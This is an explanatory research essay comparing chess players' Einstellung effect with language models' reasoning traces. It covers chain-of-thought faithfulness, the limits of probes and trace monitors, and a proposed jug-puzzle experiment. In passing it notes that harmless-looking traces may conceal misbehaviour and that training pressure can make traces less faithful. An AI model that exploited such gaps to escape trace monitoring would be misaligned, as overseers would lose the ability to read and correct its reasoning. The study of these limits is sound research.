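Training can also change which kinds of mismatch are common. Li and colleagues compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, this training reduced continuation from 58% of mismatches to 37% and raised contradiction from 7% to 29%. At 7 billion parameters, the mix hardly changed. A monitor designed around the most common mismatch in one model could therefore miss mismatches in another. None of these studies covers the strongest private models, because outsiders cannot record their internal activity.

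## How far the comparison between chess players and language models holds

The chess studies and the experiments on language models have an obvious resemblance. A familiar answer arrives early, talk of alternatives follows, and a second record shows little sign of those alternatives. As an argument, the comparison might run like this:

1. Chess players who had found a familiar mate said truthfully that they were looking for a shorter one.
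2. Their eye movements show that they examined few real alternatives.
3. When a model writes that it is looking for another solution, it is giving the same kind of report.
4. A readout of the model's internal activity can check that report, as gaze checked the players' reports.
5. Therefore, a model's statement that it is considering alternatives is weak evidence that it is doing so.

No published source appears to make this argument. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) discuss other human parallels. One is the finding that people often give plausible but wrong reasons for their choices. Another, which they call speculative, concerns patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated. The hemisphere that controls speech invents reasons for actions the other one started. In both cases people explain something they have already done, whereas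 the chess players described what they were trying to do.

*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which tested models' explanations of chess moves, but does not discuss the Einstellung effect.

Findings about people don't always carry over to models. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six tasks on which deliberation makes people do worse. Written reasoning clearly hurt the models of the time on only three of them.

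### What the players' reports establish

The first premise is well supported. The players were shocked to learn the answer, and in the think-aloud study, those who failed searched about as long as those who succeeded.

The five players probably did search, but only narrowly and briefly. If so, the comparison suggests at most that language models' search may be narrow. It gives no reason to think that models don't search at all.

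The chess players were honest but misjudged how well they had searched. A language model could likewise write a misleading sentence about its search without any intent to deceive, because such sentences were common in its training. A mismatch between a model's reasoning trace and its internal activity is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model is hiding something.

### A model reads what it has written

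The third premise does not account for a large difference between speech and a reasoning trace. A chess player can stop talking and keep searching. In the water-jug experiment by Blech and colleagues, the Einstellung effect was equally large whether people spoke or worked in silence.

A language model depends on its text much more heavily than people depend on notes, which supplement a memory that lasts. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds while they solve a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval the person can read the board, think and add one word. If they work something out but don't write it down, they have to work it out again.

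When a model writes "let me look for a shorter solution", that sentence becomes part of the input for every later word. The sentence may start a search that would not otherwise have happened, and in that respect it is more like an instruction than a report.

Text can change what a model does even when it is unrelated to the problem and doesn't accurately describe anything the model has done. Parfenova had Qwen2.5-32B rank every legal move in 50 chess endgames. Given only the position, the model ranked the correct move in its top three 42% of the time. When she added a brief explanation that another model had written for a different puzzle, the figure fell to 26%. With longer explanations that included calculation, it fell from 40% to 22%.

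Traces are also usually more specific than the players' reports. After writing that it is looking for something shorter, a model often names steps that a reader can compare with the problem. This makes traces more like the reports of the opening specialists, who named the right plan and rejected it.

Specific language can still mislead. In Parfenova's pawn endgames, GPT-4.1-mini's explanations often mentioned a standard idea for that kind of position. These explanations were more consistent with the chosen move. After Parfenova removed explicit mentions of the move, another run of the model could guess it from 55% of them, compared with 26% of the other explanations. But the chosen move was correct only 14% of the time when the explanation mentioned a standard idea, compared with 11% when it didn't.

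Language models also differ from the chess players in their training. Nobody had rewarded the players for describing their search in a particular way. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain that developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which shapes the trace only indirectly. If developers also reward traces for being short or looking acceptable, the text may become a less faithful record of how the model decides. A remark about looking for alternatives might remain after training because it leads to better answers, or merely because it doesn't make them worse.

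The third premise therefore holds for a model's statement that it is looking for something else, but not for the whole trace. The rest of the trace may contain the moves that were missing from the players' published reports.

### A readout is not a record of looking

A probe and an eye tracker measure different stages of problem solving, which limits the comparison in the fourth premise. An eye tracker records gaze, which helps determine what information a player takes in. A model receives the whole problem as text, and a probe measures its internal activity later, when that activity already points towards an answer.

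Language models have a component called attention, which calculates how much each earlier word contributes to processing the current one. Attention differs from gaze because a model calculates many sets of these weights in each layer, whereas a person's eyes point at one place at a time. A word with a small weight in one set may have a large weight in another, or may affect the answer through the words in between. A low weight is therefore much weaker evidence that something was ignored than a player's failure to look at part of the board.

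A better comparison for a probe would be to interrupt the chess players every second and ask for their best answer so far. Even the grandmasters who later found the shorter mate would have answered "the smothered mate" until they found it, though they were really searching.

The same applies to a model whose internal activity favours one answer while the text discusses others. Gaze is more informative in this respect, because it gives at least some indication of what a player was examining. A closer equivalent to gaze would be a readout of every candidate the model is processing, including those it rejects. Han and colleagues took a step in that direction with a probe that identified the next candidate a model would name, but they tested it just before the name appeared.

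These corrections narrow the conclusion. A model's statement that it is looking for alternatives doesn't show how many it considered, and the model may have considered some even if the readout didn't change.

### Competing views of reasoning traces

Researchers disagree about how much the rest of a trace can add. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that it depends on the task. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarizes their work as showing that when a task is difficult enough, models need the trace to complete the computation, so their reasoning has to appear in it.

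Korbak and colleagues explain that information passes through a model's layers in one direction, so the model can carry out only a limited number of steps that each depend on the last before it produces a word. A longer series of steps has to pass through the text. They distinguish this necessity from a tendency to think out loud, which is less dependable. They add that the text may still leave out other relevant reasoning, and that a model could in principle use words in a way people don't understand.

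In a two-solution problem used to test the Einstellung effect, the familiar solution already gives the model a valid answer, so it can finish without searching further. In a one-solution problem, the model has to find the better solution, and if that takes many steps, at least some of them must appear in the text. The need to write out steps therefore offers the least protection when a model has a familiar answer and writes that it is looking for another. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) challenges the view that this need is enough to make monitoring reliable.

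Levy and colleagues think of a trace as stored working state, not as a message to a reader. Their example is a program that calculates a sequence beginning 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs the first five numbers to calculate 42, but those numbers don't explain how it does so. It could even add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Similarly, when a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", the sentence might have a function unrelated to reconsidering.

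The example shows only what models could do with that sentence. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on human language may encourage models to use words in their ordinary sense, and Korbak and colleagues believe current models mostly do. Still, the example is a good reason to judge such a sentence by what happens after it.

Barez and colleagues argue that traces are not explanations. They say a faithful trace must be logically sound, include the factors that mattered and contain steps that the answer depends on. In one of their examples, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change. A reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's. Barez and colleagues still support using traces for communication, provided that researchers check them by other means before treating them as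 explanations.

In a reply published in the proceedings of a July 2026 conference, Zaman and Srivastava object that an incomplete trace can still be faithful in what it includes. Besides replacing traces with dots, they retrained models to forget individual steps from traces that had not mentioned an influential hint. For one small Llama model, forgetting a single step changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test. However, they tested the retrained model without a trace, so the result shows only that the knowledge behind a step mattered to the answer, and the written step itself may not have.

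In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) treat imperfect faithfulness as something to measure and improve, not as a reason to discard traces. They define reasoning as a search in which the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found. By that definition, a model that announces a search, repeats its first answer and always stops there is not searching, even if its text sounds thoughtful.

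Korbak and colleagues want to monitor traces for signs of misbehaviour, and a trace can be useful for that even if it is incomplete. If a model writes "Let's hack", a monitor can act on that, but a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety. Similarly, an alternative that a model writes out and tests has at least become part of what the model reads next, but the model may also have briefly considered alternatives that it didn't write down.

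### "Let me look for a shorter solution"

Luchins's jugs give a simple example. Suppose a model has just seen five problems solved by the long method. It now has to measure out 20 units with jugs of 23, 49 and 3, using as few steps as possible. It writes 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, followed by "let me look for a shorter solution". It might continue in any of these ways:

- It repeats 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20 and says that this is the shortest solution.
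- It tries 49 − 23 − 3 = 23 and 49 − 3 − 3 = 43, then gives up.
- It tries 23 − 3 = 20 and changes its answer.
- It writes nothing more about the search, but gives 23 − 3 as its answer.

The statement is the same in each case. In the first, the model only checks its old answer. In the second, it tries two new sums, but both start from the largest jug, as the familiar method does. The second case is closest to what the chess players probably did. The last case shows that a model can find an alternative without writing out the search, which is plausible here because the search takes only one subtraction.

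In the first two cases, the model favours the long method throughout, so a readout of the favoured answer would probably look much the same in both. We can distinguish them by the written sums. We can also be fairly confident that the model in the first case didn't silently find 23 − 3, because it had been asked for the shortest solution and would probably have given it, though it might have silently tried something that failed.

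*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes a "recheck", which verifies an earlier result, from a "rethink", which changes the approach or introduces a new one. Much of the reflection in the traces it examined consisted of repeated rechecks. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) also reports that checking after a first answer mostly repeats the earlier reasoning. In *First Try Matters* (2025), a study of eight models on mathematics problems, over 90% of reflections after a first answer confirmed that answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

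If a model's first answer is usually right, genuine checking will usually confirm it, so these figures don't show that the checking wasn't genuine. A problem with both a longer and a shorter solution is a better test, because rechecking a correct answer can't show whether a shorter one exists.

### An experiment to match the chess study

Chess may be a poor choice for testing this. In Parfenova's study, even the better models in her main comparison suggested a legal move only about half the time. Newer models may do better, but puzzles like Luchins's also have the advantage that a program can list every solution and recognise every attempt. Researchers would need new puzzles with solutions longer than a single subtraction, so that a model could not remember the answers or easily work them out without writing.

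The experiment would have four parts.

1. **A one-solution control.** Each puzzle has a two-solution and a one-solution version, which differ in one number. The model sees each version in a separate session and always has to find the shortest solution. Researchers keep only the pairs whose one-solution version it reliably solves.
2. **A count of alternatives.** After the model first writes the familiar solution, a program counts the different solutions it tries. Repeating an old one adds nothing, and neither does a remark such as "I'm not sure". *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar rule, under which merely expressing uncertainty doesn't count as reflection. The program also records how many attempts are variations on the familiar method.
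3. **An internal readout.** A probe trained on other puzzles estimates after each step how strongly the model favours the familiar solution. A second probe does the same for the shorter one.
4. **An edit.** Researchers cut the trace just before "let me look for a shorter solution". They let the model continue 50 times with that sentence in place and 50 times with a neutral sentence instead.

If researchers remove a sentence from a reasoning trace and the model writes a similar one soon after, the removal will seem to have no effect, so they would have to block similar sentences too. They should also try several neutral replacements, since Parfenova's results show that even irrelevant text can change a model's choices.

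Fifty continuations per condition would be enough to detect a fairly large effect on one puzzle. If the model found the shorter solution 30% of the time with the statement and 10% without it, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 35 points. Detecting smaller effects would require more continuations, and a general conclusion would require many puzzles.

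The count and the edit together would separate several possibilities on the two-solution version.

| Alternatives tried after the statement | Success without the statement | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Unchanged | The statement starts no visible search and makes no difference to the answer |
| Several, mostly variations on the familiar method | Unchanged | The model searches, but narrowly, as the chess players probably did |
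| Several of different kinds | Lower | The statement starts a useful search |
| Several of different kinds | Unchanged | The model searches, but would have done as well without announcing it |
| Almost none | Lower | The statement helps in some other way, perhaps by prompting silent calculation |

Researchers would need to compare how many kinds of solution the model tried on the two-solution and one-solution versions. If it tried equally few on both, its search would be narrow in general, not because of the familiar solution. If it tried more on the one-solution version, it might have stopped early on the two-solution version because it already had a valid answer. Requiring the model to make ten different attempts before answering would help test that explanation.

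The one-solution version would also test the probe. The probe's readout of the familiar solution should fall once the model finds that this method fails. If the readout stayed high while the model gave the correct short solution, the probe would be measuring something other than the model's choice.

On the two-solution version, a high reading for the familiar solution would mean little by itself. A rise in the reading for the shorter solution before the text mentioned it would be more interesting. It would resemble the eye movements of Sheridan and Reingold's successful experts, who gradually looked away from the familiar move before announcing a better one. If the reading rose briefly but the text never mentioned the shorter solution, that would suggest the model had considered it and dropped it. To rule out a false alarm, researchers would check that the reading rose less often in puzzles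 where the shorter method fails.

Researchers could give people the same puzzles they give models. In their 2010 review, Bilalić and colleagues proposed recording eye movements and think-aloud reports together during Luchins's task. If people also had to say every sum they tried, their reports would be about as specific as a model's trace, and the same program could count the alternatives in both.
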